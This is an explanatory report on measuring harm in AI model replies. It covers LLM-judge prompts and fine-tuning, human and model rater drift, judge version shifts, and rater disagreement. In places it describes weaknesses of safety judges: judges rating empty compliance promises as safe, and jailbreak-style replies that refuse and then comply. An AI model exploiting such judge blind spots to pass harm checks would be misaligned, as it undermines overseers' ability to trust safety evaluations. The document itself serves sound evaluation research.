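With four published prompts, GPT-4o's average scores ranged from 0.507 to 0.750. One of these prompts had five levels but was vague about whether a reply had to be relevant or useful. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored replies that only repeated the request at 4.66 out of 5 on average, higher than the 4.01 average for some harmful replies that began with a refusal and then complied.

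A clearer rule didn't solve the problem. Under the JailbreakBench prompt, a reply is safe if it agrees to help but contains no harmful content, yet GPT-4o gave such replies an average score of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a request for ways to steal a neighbour's puppy, an empty promise of a guide scored 1.0, while a reply that described real methods scored 0.667.

The researchers then replaced the guidelines in this prompt with their three criteria. They told the judge that a reply isn't useful if it adds nothing to the request, and let it answer "Uncertain" as well as yes or no. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 0.730 to 0.786. Its score on empty promises alone rose from 0.506 to 0.679. A judge that always gave the promise and the lowest-rated harmful reply the same rating would score 0.5 on that measure.

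The third answer may explain some of this gain, because it lets the judge separate replies that would otherwise tie. The revised prompt also contains the definition of harm that the researchers used to build the test. Frame-of-reference training similarly teaches raters the standard that the examiner will use. Neither approach can show that the standard is right.

Revision also needs reference ratings, because Han and Kim found that clearer wording alone can make judges agree more without bringing them detectably closer to experts. But testing a prompt on the same reference ratings used to revise it tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 50 replies, and each version would match the reference on 70% of all replies. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 82% by luck alone, or about 74% if the team uses 500 replies. Real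 versions share many of their errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the team still needs a second set of replies to find out how good the chosen prompt is.

#### Fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 300 pairs of requests and replies, none from the benchmark. People had labelled only 100 of the pairs. The other 200 labels came from ROUGE, a simple measure of how many words from a reference text reappear in another text. For these, the researchers took the 100 replies with the most overlap and the 100 with the least.

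The best version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure used as a training signal, scored 0.823 on the benchmark, higher than GPT-4o with any of the prompts. An empty promise shares few words with a detailed harmful reply, so ROUGE usually separates the two. The fine-tuned model scored 0.896 overall and 0.967 on empty promises. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o with the revised prompt at separating harmful replies from safe ones (0.934 against 0.945 to 0.949).

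The results don't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because the revised prompt ran on a different model and the comparison has no score for Qwen before fine-tuning. Most of the advantage also disappeared on new material. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the judge supplied with HarmBench, the collection of harmful prompts that Berlin and Swanda also used:

| Test | Fine-tuned model | HarmBench's judge |
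| --- | --- | --- |
| *HarmMetric Eval* score | 0.896 | 0.436 |
| Match with human labels on HarmBench examples | 82.9% | 82.5% |

The tests measure different things, and HarmBench's judge may have had an advantage on its own examples. The fine-tuned model did at least match it on those examples after training on only 300 pairs. But the first row alone would lead a team to expect a much larger improvement in everyday use than the second row supports.

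Neither method has been shown to teach a judge the levels of a harm scale. The benchmark doesn't rank the four harmful replies to each request, so a judge could get a perfect score without distinguishing level 3 from level 4. To fine-tune a judge for that distinction, a harm team would need reference ratings at both levels, including for replies close to the boundary. Training only on the clearest cases, as the researchers mostly did with ROUGE, might not teach the judge where the boundary lies.

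### Should people and models get the same materials?

To compare ratings from people and LLM judges, a team should give both the same definitions, rulings on hard cases and reference ratings. If human raters learn that a warning lowers the harm level only when it would get the user to a doctor in time, but the judge's prompt leaves this out, the team can't learn anything about either kind of rater from a disagreement about warnings.

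The rules can be presented differently to human raters and LLM judges. Pulakos had to drop two of seven dimensions because students couldn't absorb them all in 90 minutes, while Berlin and Swanda gave LLM judges definitions of more than 300 lines. Human raters might get a two-page summary, a practice session and a searchable list of rulings, and the judge might get the full text every time. The summary has to include any ruling that often changes which level an item gets, like the one on piracy in Berlin and Swanda's study.

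The practice cases should probably differ too, because human and model raters make different mistakes. GPT-4o needed help with empty promises, which most people would presumably recognise at once. People may need more practice with drug doses, or with long agent logs in which one dangerous step is easy to miss. The experiments on matched training offer some indirect support, since students improved most when their training addressed the task they were given.

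Tailoring the training materials to people and to the judge makes a later difference between their ratings harder to interpret, since either the raters or their training could have caused it. A team could check by giving some human raters the judge's full text and examples, giving the judge the human summary, and having all of them rate the same new replies. If the difference shrinks when people and the judge use the same materials, the tailoring caused part of it.

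## How do raters drift, and how can drift be detected?

Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater applies an unchanged rubric. It can make ratings from people and LLM judges less comparable, even when both are given the same materials. A human rater who put the blood-pressure reply at level 4 in the first week of a project may put it at level 3 in the eighth, and an LLM judge's ratings may shift if the provider replaces the model it runs on.

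Drift is hard to see in everyday ratings because a rise in the average harm level may mean that the raters have become stricter or that the new replies are more harmful. Re-rating old replies helps separate these explanations. In this invented example, three raters matched the reference ratings for five replies in week 1 and rated the same replies again in week 8.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Average |
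| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1, all three raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Week 8, rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Week 8, rater B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Week 8, rater C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 |

Rater A has become stricter, which shifts the average. Rater B has started to avoid the ends of the scale, which leaves the average unchanged but alters how often each level appears. Rater C uses every level as often as before but on the wrong replies, so the loss of accuracy is visible only when the ratings are compared reply by reply. If a fourth rater repeated all five original ratings but gave higher levels to that week's new replies, it would probably be because the new replies were more harmful.

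### How long does training last?

Research on performance appraisal offers little evidence on drift. Managers usually rate a few people once a year, which doesn't produce a long run of ratings, and training experiments mostly test raters soon after training.

*Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* (Mulqueen, Baker and Dismukes, 2000) reports on the training of 33 airline instructors who assess flight crews. The instructors rated videotapes of two crews, discussed their disagreements and then rated a third crew. The researchers did not test them again later, so the study doesn't show how consistent they remained.

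One instructor gave the weakest crew 41 points where the Rasch model predicted 32, then later that day, after the discussion, rated the best crew lower than predicted. The instructor may have overcorrected, or may just have had an unusual opinion of both crews. Showing one of the earlier tapes again at the end would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Feedback doesn't reliably fix differences in strictness either. *“On the same page”?*, a study of family doctors who examine medical students, found no evidence that feedback on their marking made the examiners more similar in strictness. Afterwards, they estimated their own strictness less accurately. A team that rates harm therefore shouldn't count on raters to notice that their standards have changed.

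### Evidence from examination marking

Most of the long-run evidence comes from people who mark examinations. As with managers, strictness in an examiner means low marks.

Raters' strictness can change within days. In a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), which Park (2011) describes in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, trained raters scored a large assessment over seven days, and their strictness differed from day to day. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) followed ten raters who each scored 134 essays on a five-level scale over four days. Each rater received the essays in a different random order, so a run of weak essays on one day is unlikely to explain a change in all the ratings.

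Six of the ten raters were fairly stable. Two gave lower marks after the first day, one gave higher marks over the first three days, and one gave higher marks on the second day but lower marks on the third and fourth. For this last rater, the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent levels fell by a factor of about 2.7 between the second and fourth days. If the rater had been equally likely to give an essay either level on the second day, the chance of the higher level would have been about 27% on the fourth.

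Average changes tend to be smaller, because some markers move up while others move down. *Changes in the severity of marking* analysed checks on markers of a national writing test for schools in England in 2008. On the shorter of two tasks, experienced markers started 0.4 of a mark below an expert panel on average, and new markers 0.9 below. By the fifth check, experienced markers' scores had risen by a quarter of a mark and new markers' by half a mark, bringing both groups closer to the experts. Most other changes were not statistically significant. But the markers knew which scripts were checks and could lose their jobs if they did badly, so their ordinary marking may have varied more.

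Raters can also drift towards one another. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated essay raters' strictness in five successive periods and found that it moved towards the group's average. The same drift in a team of harm raters would raise agreement without necessarily raising accuracy. For example, raters who discuss their cases every day might all adopt the most confident colleague's reading of level 4.

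Raters can drift in more than strictness. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied scoring of the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American students take for college credit. As scoring progressed, some raters' accuracy changed, and others changed how they used the levels. Experience may not prevent changes in accuracy. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time, but new raters, experienced raters and team leaders had similar accuracy and similar changes in it.

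#### Fatigue and the order of cases

Ratings could change over a long session because raters tire, or because of contrast, where a mediocre case looks worse after an excellent one. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* separated the two by inserting the same filmed performances at different points in a clinical exam. Examiners scored the performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in the exam, a small effect (standardised size 0.35). The controlled comparison found no contrast effect. The study can't show that tiredness caused the lower scores, and earlier studies found that scores sometimes rose and sometimes fell during an exam.

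Harm raters might tire in the same way, especially if they score thousands of replies, as the annotators in Ford and colleagues' study did. They might also become desensitised and give lower levels to the kinds of replies that once shocked them. Evidence on this seems scarce, because research on content moderators has focused on their wellbeing rather than on whether their standards shift.

#### Changes over months and years

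A team can estimate each rater's strictness once and correct later ratings for it, but the correction goes out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested such corrections on the clinical skills exam for American medical licences. The corrections could lose much of their value over several months, and in some cases became counterproductive. If a rater was half a level too strict in January but is accurate by June, subtracting half a level from the June ratings makes them half a level too low.

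Staff turnover adds to the problem. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' strictness and consistency were hard to predict from year to year. The group was less stable when newcomers replaced many of its members.

Even so, drift had little effect on final scores in one large testing programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises three company researchers' analysis of English and mathematics tests in several American states from 2016 to 2018. The estimated total effect was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

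The reassuring result may not apply to harm ratings. A student's final score combines many questions, so one rater's drift on one question has little effect on it. But a single harm rating can decide whether a reply goes to urgent review, and a harm rate from a small team can change when the team's standards change.

Park also found in simulations that changes in raters' strictness had a minimal effect on how accurately essays were classified, while changes in their ability to tell good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. But a statistical model classified the essays, using estimates of each rater's strictness from the data. A team that applies a fixed release threshold to raw ratings doesn't have this protection against changes in strictness.

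### When harmful replies become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found a kind of drift that could matter a lot for harm ratings in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them or paid them to be consistent. The same pattern appeared when threatening faces became rare among neutral ones and when unethical research proposals became rare among ethical ones.

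Harmful replies also become rarer when a model gets safer. Suppose the true share of harmful replies falls from 20% to 10%, and another 10% are borderline replies that belong at level 1. If raters start putting half of these borderline replies at level 2, the measured harm rate will be 15%, and the model will seem to have improved half as much as it did.

Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect, in which people narrowed a category when its members became more common. Raters who spend a month on replies to deliberately dangerous prompts might therefore miss milder harms afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested either effect on harm levels with written anchors. A clear anchor should make a category less likely to widen, though raters still have to interpret phrases such as "could plausibly need hospital treatment".

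Desensitisation would lower ratings and this effect would raise them, so the two could cancel out in the average. A stable average therefore doesn't prove that raters have kept the same standard for every kind of reply.

An LLM judge that rates each reply in a separate prompt has no information about how common harmful replies have become. Putting 50 replies in one prompt lets the judge compare them, so a team that batches replies to save money should check whether the level a reply gets depends on the others in its batch.

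### When raters revise their criteria

Raters also learn what they want to see in outputs by grading them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners using a tool that helps people build automated checks on language-model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

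Reading replies can change how people think they should be rated, which is useful while a team is still writing its rubric. A designer who had never thought about warnings might read ten replies that end with "see a doctor" and realise that the rubric needs a ruling on them. During routine rating, such a change is a problem, because a rater who privately adopts the ruling in week 3 will rate similar replies differently in weeks 2 and 4.

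A team can deal with rater drift by having raters log hard cases, ruling on them at fixed times and numbering each new version of the rubric. If a ruling affects many replies, raters should re-rate a sample from before the change. The team can then report how much of a change in the harm rate comes from the ruling.

### How LLM judges change

A fixed model with a fixed prompt doesn't tire or learn from its earlier ratings. Its ratings can still vary between runs if its output is sampled at random, but this variation may be small. In Tiwari's test of two small judge models, three runs gave identical scores for more than 90% of replies. A new model version can change ratings much more, and it affects every rating after the switch.

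Sunkavalli measured five such changes by having old and new versions score essays from Brazil's national school exam, which are marked on five criteria. The table shows how far each update moved the average mark on a criterion and how it changed quadratic weighted kappa. Sunkavalli reports the largest shift, 0.67 of a step, and the other shifts are calculated from the study's results for total scores.

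| Update | Size of shift (rubric steps per criterion) | 90% interval for the change in kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.67 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | 0.63 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | 0.36 | −0.013 to 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.10 | −0.021 to −0.001 |

The two Sonnet updates moved the marks in opposite directions, so a team couldn't have predicted the second shift from the first. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five cases, improving in two and worsening in two. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change strictness but leave agreement about the same.

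A new version can also stop using most of the scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 scored the same proposals, and 3.2 gave 93% of them a single score. The switch replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Random selection would have replaced about 70%, so the new ranking kept little of the old one. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the new scores no longer distinguish most of the proposals.

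These studies scored essays and proposals, so the size of the shifts may differ for harm ratings. The judge's prompt can also shift ratings, since changing only the order of questions changed how readily some models flagged hateful comments. A team should record the exact model version, prompt and settings with every rating. If the provider offers only a name that always points to its latest model, the team can notice a switch only by re-rating items regularly.

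A stable judge can also become less accurate because the world changes. A model whose training data doesn't cover a newly banned drug or a new slang term for self-harm will keep giving old replies the same levels but misjudge new ones. Re-rating old replies won't reveal this, so the team needs to add recent replies with new reference ratings.

### Re-rating a hidden set

The most direct test for drift is to have raters score a fixed set of replies at intervals. With human raters, the team should mix these replies into ordinary batches without marking them, since raters may take more care over a known check. The English marking data had this weakness. Human raters may also remember striking replies, so the team could rotate several sets of similar difficulty. Memory isn't a problem with an LLM judge unless someone puts the set in its prompt or training data.

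Mixing in old replies has a second possible benefit for human raters. If a model has become so safe that harmful replies are rare, adding known harmful ones would keep raters using the upper levels of the scale and might limit the widening that Levari and colleagues found. The team would have to exclude the added replies when it calculates the model's harm rate.

#### How many replies?

The number depends on the smallest shift that the team wants to detect, $\delta$, and on the standard deviation $s$ of the differences between a rater's first and second ratings. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, the usual approximation is:

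$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power, which is the chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift of 0.2 of a level and a standard deviation of 0.8, this gives (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.2)² = 125.4, which rounds up to 126 replies. Detecting a shift of half a level would take 21 replies, and detecting a shift of 0.1 of a level would take about 500.

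To test each rater separately, the team needs every rater to score all 126 replies. With 12 raters, that is 1,512 extra ratings per check. Ratings from an LLM judge are usually much cheaper, so the team can afford a larger set of replies for the judge.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a rater never changes and the team runs 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops an alternative for LLM judges that is "anytime-valid", meaning its error rate holds however often the team checks the results. The method is meant to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it rates. The researchers tested it by replacing the judge with a smaller model in one case and giving the original judge a harsher prompt in another.

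A content filter stopped the judge from re-scoring three of 1,498 ordinary chatbot replies with the harsher prompt, and the researchers kept the old scores for those three. Filters would probably block more replies in a harm set, particularly at the top levels, and keeping the old scores would hide any drift there. A harm team should therefore check how many replies are affected before doing the same.

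#### Choosing the replies without creating false drift

Most replies are harmless, so a random set of 126 may contain very few at the upper levels. If 89% belong at level 1, as in the ratings of Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies, only about 14 will be above level 1. A team might therefore choose equal numbers from each level, but this can make a stable rater appear to drift.

Suppose a rater put 900 replies at level 1 and 100 at level 2. The rater is somewhat inconsistent but hasn't changed. If the rater reread all 1,000, 45 of the level 1 replies would move up and 45 of the level 2 replies would move down, so the totals would stay the same. The team selects 100 replies from each level.

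| Original level | Selected | Level 1 on re-rating | Level 2 on re-rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The average falls from 1.5 to 1.3 because of how the replies were selected, but an ordinary paired t-test gives a t statistic of about −6.2, which could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of leniency. Many of the original level 2 ratings were accidental high scores, and choosing equal numbers gave these replies far more weight than they had in the full set.

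Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, studied this problem in exam scoring by both human raters and automated engines. To correct for it, they compare the new scores, for each original level, with a second set of scores from the original period. In the example, a second reading in the original period would also have moved about 5% of the level 1 replies up and 45% of the level 2 replies down, so the comparison would correctly show no drift.

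They tested several versions of the remedy in simulations covering 78,750 combinations of sample size, scoring behaviour and selection method. On average, the corrected tests gave false alarms about 2% of the time or less when nothing had changed, however the responses were chosen, and detected 75% to 79% of real changes. Versions that used only the order of the levels detected changes nearly as often as those that treated the steps between levels as equal, so they are a good choice for harm scales.

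A simpler option is to select replies using an expert panel's reference ratings and have each rater score the set once at the start. Later scores can then be compared directly with that baseline, because the rater's own errors didn't affect which replies were selected.

The team should also check each level separately. If a set of 126 replies contains 20 at level 5 and a rater now puts all of them at level 4, the average falls by only 0.16. A test designed to detect a shift of 0.2 could easily miss this drop, even though none of those 20 replies would reach a queue reserved for level 5.

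### Adding time to the Rasch model

A hidden set measures drift on a few replies. A many-facet Rasch model can use all the ratings if it gives each rater a separate term for every period. For a single question, Uto's version can be written as:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = 1.7\,(H - R_t - T_k), \qquad R_t \sim \text{Normal}(R_{t-1}, \sigma)$$

The symbols mean the same as before, except that $R_t$ is the rater's term in period $t$ and each rater has separate thresholds $T_k$. The factor 1.7 only sets the unit of measurement. The second expression means that a rater's term in one period is probably close to its value in the previous period, and $\sigma$ measures how much that rater's term tends to change between periods.

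This assumption helps most when data are sparse. In Uto's simulations, it reduced the typical error in the estimates of strictness by 0.079 when every rater scored every essay, and by 0.124 when only two raters scored each one. But the assumption can hide real drift if the analyst assumes in advance that $\sigma$ is very small. Uto's model also keeps thresholds fixed over time, so it would not directly reveal a rater who had started to avoid the ends of the scale. Fitting separate thresholds for early and late ratings would show this, but would take more data.

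An LLM judge's ratings may shift abruptly when its version changes, so it makes more sense to treat each version as a new rater than to assume gradual change.

The model also needs replies that link the periods, just as it needs shared replies to link the raters. Repeating some of January's replies in February provides this link. So does giving raters the same replies in different random orders over the two months, as Uto did with the essays.

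### Linking an old judge to a new one

When a team replaces a judge, it can have the new judge rate replies that the old one already rated. Testing organisations do something similar when markers change. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used re-scored tests from one year to put the next year's results on the same scale.

Suppose the old judge rates 8% of model A's replies at level 4 or above. The team then switches judges, and the new judge rates 12% of model B's replies at those levels. When the new judge re-rates model A's replies, it rates 11% that high, so three of the four extra percentage points come from the change of judge and only one from the model. Without this re-rating, model B would look 50% more dangerous than model A.

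This calculation assumes that the judges differ by the same amount on both models' replies. That may be false if, for example, model B gives more medical advice and the new judge is unusually strict about medicine. Running both judges on model B's replies too would test the assumption, but this is possible only while the old judge is available. A team should therefore start running both judges as soon as the provider announces that it will retire the old one.

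The team should run each judge twice on the shared replies to find out how many ratings change when the version stays the same. Human reference ratings for some of these replies are just as important, because a difference between two judges doesn't show which one is right. After two of the five updates Sunkavalli measured, the newer judge agreed better with human scores, and converting its ratings back to the old scale might have lost some of that improvement. If the new judge is more accurate, the team can use it to re-rate the old replies and revise the earlier harm rates.

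## When is disagreement between raters an error?

Human reference ratings can show which of two judges is more accurate only if those ratings are right. Suppose two careful people rate the same reply 2 and 4. A team can decide that at least one of them made a mistake, or accept both ratings as honest reports of how harmful people find it. Psychologists have argued about the same choice for decades, because performance appraisal ratings often depend more on the rater than on the person being rated.

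### How much of a rating comes from the rater

In multisource appraisal, bosses, colleagues and subordinates rate the same manager. With two raters from each group, researchers can estimate how much of the variance in ratings comes from the manager's performance, from views that a group shares, and from the individual rater. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) compares its estimates with those of Mount and colleagues (1998) and those in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000).

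| Source of variance | Mount and colleagues, 1998 | Scullen and colleagues, 2000 | Hoffman and colleagues, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The individual rater | 72% | 58% | 55% |
| The rater's group | Not separated | 8% | 22% |
| The manager's performance | Under 10% | 23% | 11% |

The rest is mostly random error. The estimate of the individual rater's share was as high as 72% partly because the model had no term for views that a group shares. When Hoffman and colleagues added such a term and reanalysed the data on the same 2,350 managers, the individual rater's share fell to 49% and the group's share was 25%.

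### The dispute over 0.52

In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) pooled earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlate at 0.52 on average. If the two supervisors' ratings measure the same thing equally well and have unrelated errors, like scores on two versions of an exam, then 0.52 is the reliability of a single supervisor's rating and the other 48% of the variance is error.

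Researchers use the reliability of ratings to correct other results. Suppose a hiring test correlates at 0.30 with supervisors' ratings. Dividing 0.30 by the square root of the ratings' reliability estimates what the correlation would be if the ratings had no error. A reliability of 0.52 gives 0.30 / √0.52 = 0.42, while a reliability of 0.80 gives only 0.34. If a harm team corrected an LLM judge's correlation with human ratings this way, it would make the judge look better by assuming that all disagreement among people is error.

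Murphy and DeShon (2000) reject the comparison with exams in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*. They argue that raters differ in systematic ways, so the variance from raters isn't random measurement error. One supervisor may know how an employee handles clients and another how the same employee manages deliveries. If the employee is better with clients, the supervisors should disagree. According to Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that the exam model is right and that Murphy and DeShon had confused reliability with validity.

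Both sides could be partly right. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues tried to estimate how much this would matter. In their first sample, of 392 managers, differences between supervisors accounted for about half the variance in overall scores. They counted roughly a third of the systematic rater variance as real information about the manager. By a rough calculation from their figures, this raises the reliability of overall scores from 0.50 to about 0.67. But the one-third figure comes from assessment centres, where it is the share of all variance that comes from candidates doing better in some exercises than in others, and nobody measured it for supervisors.

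Jackson and colleagues cite more direct evidence from occupations where two raters watch the same person at the same time. The provisional reliability of these ratings is about 0.80, which suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they have seen different things, although the work may also have been easier to judge.

Harm raters read the same reply, so their disagreements are harder to defend than those of raters who saw different evidence. But a nurse and an accountant can still notice different dangers in the same sentence about blood-pressure tablets. That is a reason to find out what the nurse knows and add it to the rubric rather than average the two ratings.

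The case for keeping groups separate is stronger. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that bosses' shared view of a manager correlated at 0.86 with colleagues' shared view but only 0.55 with subordinates'. People at different levels may see different sides of a manager, or each group may have its own bias. Hoffman and colleagues accept that the cause is unclear. Either way, a single average would hide the difference. A team that recruits both doctors and patients to rate harm should likewise report each group's ratings separately before combining them.

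### Ratings that have consequences

Raters may also disagree because some have a reason to give ratings they don't believe are accurate. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies that compared ratings made for different purposes. Ratings for decisions such as pay and promotion were 0.32 standard deviations higher than ratings for research or employee development. Jawahar and Williams got 0.32 by dividing the uncorrected difference of 0.25 by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.60, so the dispute about reliability affects this result too.

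The difference was 0.41 in workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories. It was also larger when people rated their subordinates (0.40) than their superiors (0.09). It was about zero in the two studies that used videotapes. It was also close to zero on behaviourally anchored scales (0.03, against 0.34 for graphic scales), but only two studies used them and the difference between formats was not significant.

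So the purpose of the ratings seems to matter most when raters have to live with the consequences. If the same motive affects employees who rate their own company's model before a launch, they would give lower harm levels. This is an inference, since no study appears to have compared harm ratings made for a release decision with ratings of the same replies made for research. A laboratory could test this cheaply by telling half its raters that the ratings will decide a release and the other half that they are for research. With an LLM judge, it would only need to change a sentence in the prompt.

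There is even less evidence about annotators' pay. Payment per item gives people a reason to hurry, and checks against the majority give them a reason to guess what others will choose. Neither gives them an obvious reason to favour the model's developer, so the appraisal result shouldn't be applied to annotators.

### Annotators' backgrounds

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and removed 19 raters for poor work. The other 104 raters' judgments were about 60% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

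Which ethnic group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters were the most likely to choose their own group's most popular answer. A team that reports only one statistic could therefore misjudge which group is more divided.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how harm ratings vary with raters' backgrounds. They had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with an example at each end of the scale and instructions to use their own values in between. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, while more educated people, men and liberals gave lower ones.

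Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. They also chose mainly borderline prompts, so these figures may not hold for ordinary traffic.

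GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's average. When it saw the person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Some of the disagreement between raters must therefore be consistent rather than careless. But it need not reflect different values, because the model could also have learned from the 100 ratings that someone uses higher numbers than other people do.

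Balancing a panel by age, gender and ethnicity is therefore not enough to capture how people differ about harm, though it may still be worth doing for particular topics. For example, Li and colleagues found that people's politics slightly changed how much weight they gave to harm to children.

### One reference or the whole distribution?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) describes two ways to collect safety ratings. Trained raters can apply detailed guidelines, or a varied crowd can report its own perceptions. A trained rater who departs from the guidelines has made an error, but an unusual rating from the crowd may be the information the researchers wanted.

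In appraisal, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones are closest to the view that there is one right answer. The main argument for a single reference label in harm rating is that the crowd can miss harm. In *DICES Dataset*, trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts rated 30% of conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and 4% safe when the majority rated them unsafe. A release rule based on the majority would have passed about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. However, the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels show what the policy requires rather than what is harmful by any wider standard.

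Aroyo and colleagues and the researchers behind *PluriHarms* argue for keeping the distribution, because a single label hides real differences between people. In this invented example, ten people rate two replies:

| | Ratings | Average | Share at level 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | Ten 3s | 3.0 | 0% |
| Reply B | Five 1s and five 5s | 3.0 | 50% |

The replies have the same average rating, even though half the panel found reply B gravely harmful. The distribution of ratings shows this split, but someone still has to decide how many objections are enough to act on, and the answer depends on who was on the panel.

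Whether to treat disagreement as an error should depend on what the raters disagree about. Whether stopping certain tablets can cause a stroke is a medical question, so an expert panel should set the reference rating, not a poll of 100 people. Whether a joke about a religion does minor or serious harm is partly a question of values, and experts on safety policy have no special authority over it. A team can still fix a level for such jokes to keep its ratings comparable, but it should name whoever chose the level and publish the distribution of ratings beside it.

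A rubric can also replace some disagreements about values with a narrower question. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark covering several countries, has annotators judge safety in the legal and social context of a named place, then rate the severity of any violation on a five-point scale. Two people who disagree about alcohol may agree on what is illegal or dangerous in a particular country. They may still disagree about what people there think, and a small panel can't represent all of those people. The Indian panel had 12 annotators, four for each of three language groups.

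### When LLM judges agree

Ten people who reach the same level independently provide strong evidence that the level is right. Ten LLM judges provide less if they tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine if it is 0 and as one if it is 1.

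*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 for a panel of nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, since at this correlation even 100 judges would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Over half of these shared mistakes came from overusing a single label, "contradiction". Harm judges would show the same pattern if they all overused level 4 for anything about drugs.

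Varying the model judges does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of replies were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

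A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

None of these studies measured harm ratings, so the numbers may differ for harm. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the reference labels. But the harm studies suggest the same pattern, since the judges Atil and colleagues tested overlapped more with one another than with students or experts. People share errors too, and the crowd raters in the *DICES Dataset* may have missed some of the same dangers. A harm team can check for shared errors by having its judges rate a few hundred replies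 that already have reference ratings, then correlating the judges' errors. If the correlation is high, the money for a tenth judge would be better spent on a human expert.

### Sorting disagreements

A team needs to know why its raters disagree before it can decide what to do. Three tests help distinguish between careless rating, an unclear rubric and differing values. Each test is familiar, but no study appears to have validated using them together on harm ratings.

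1. Have raters score the same replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier levels.
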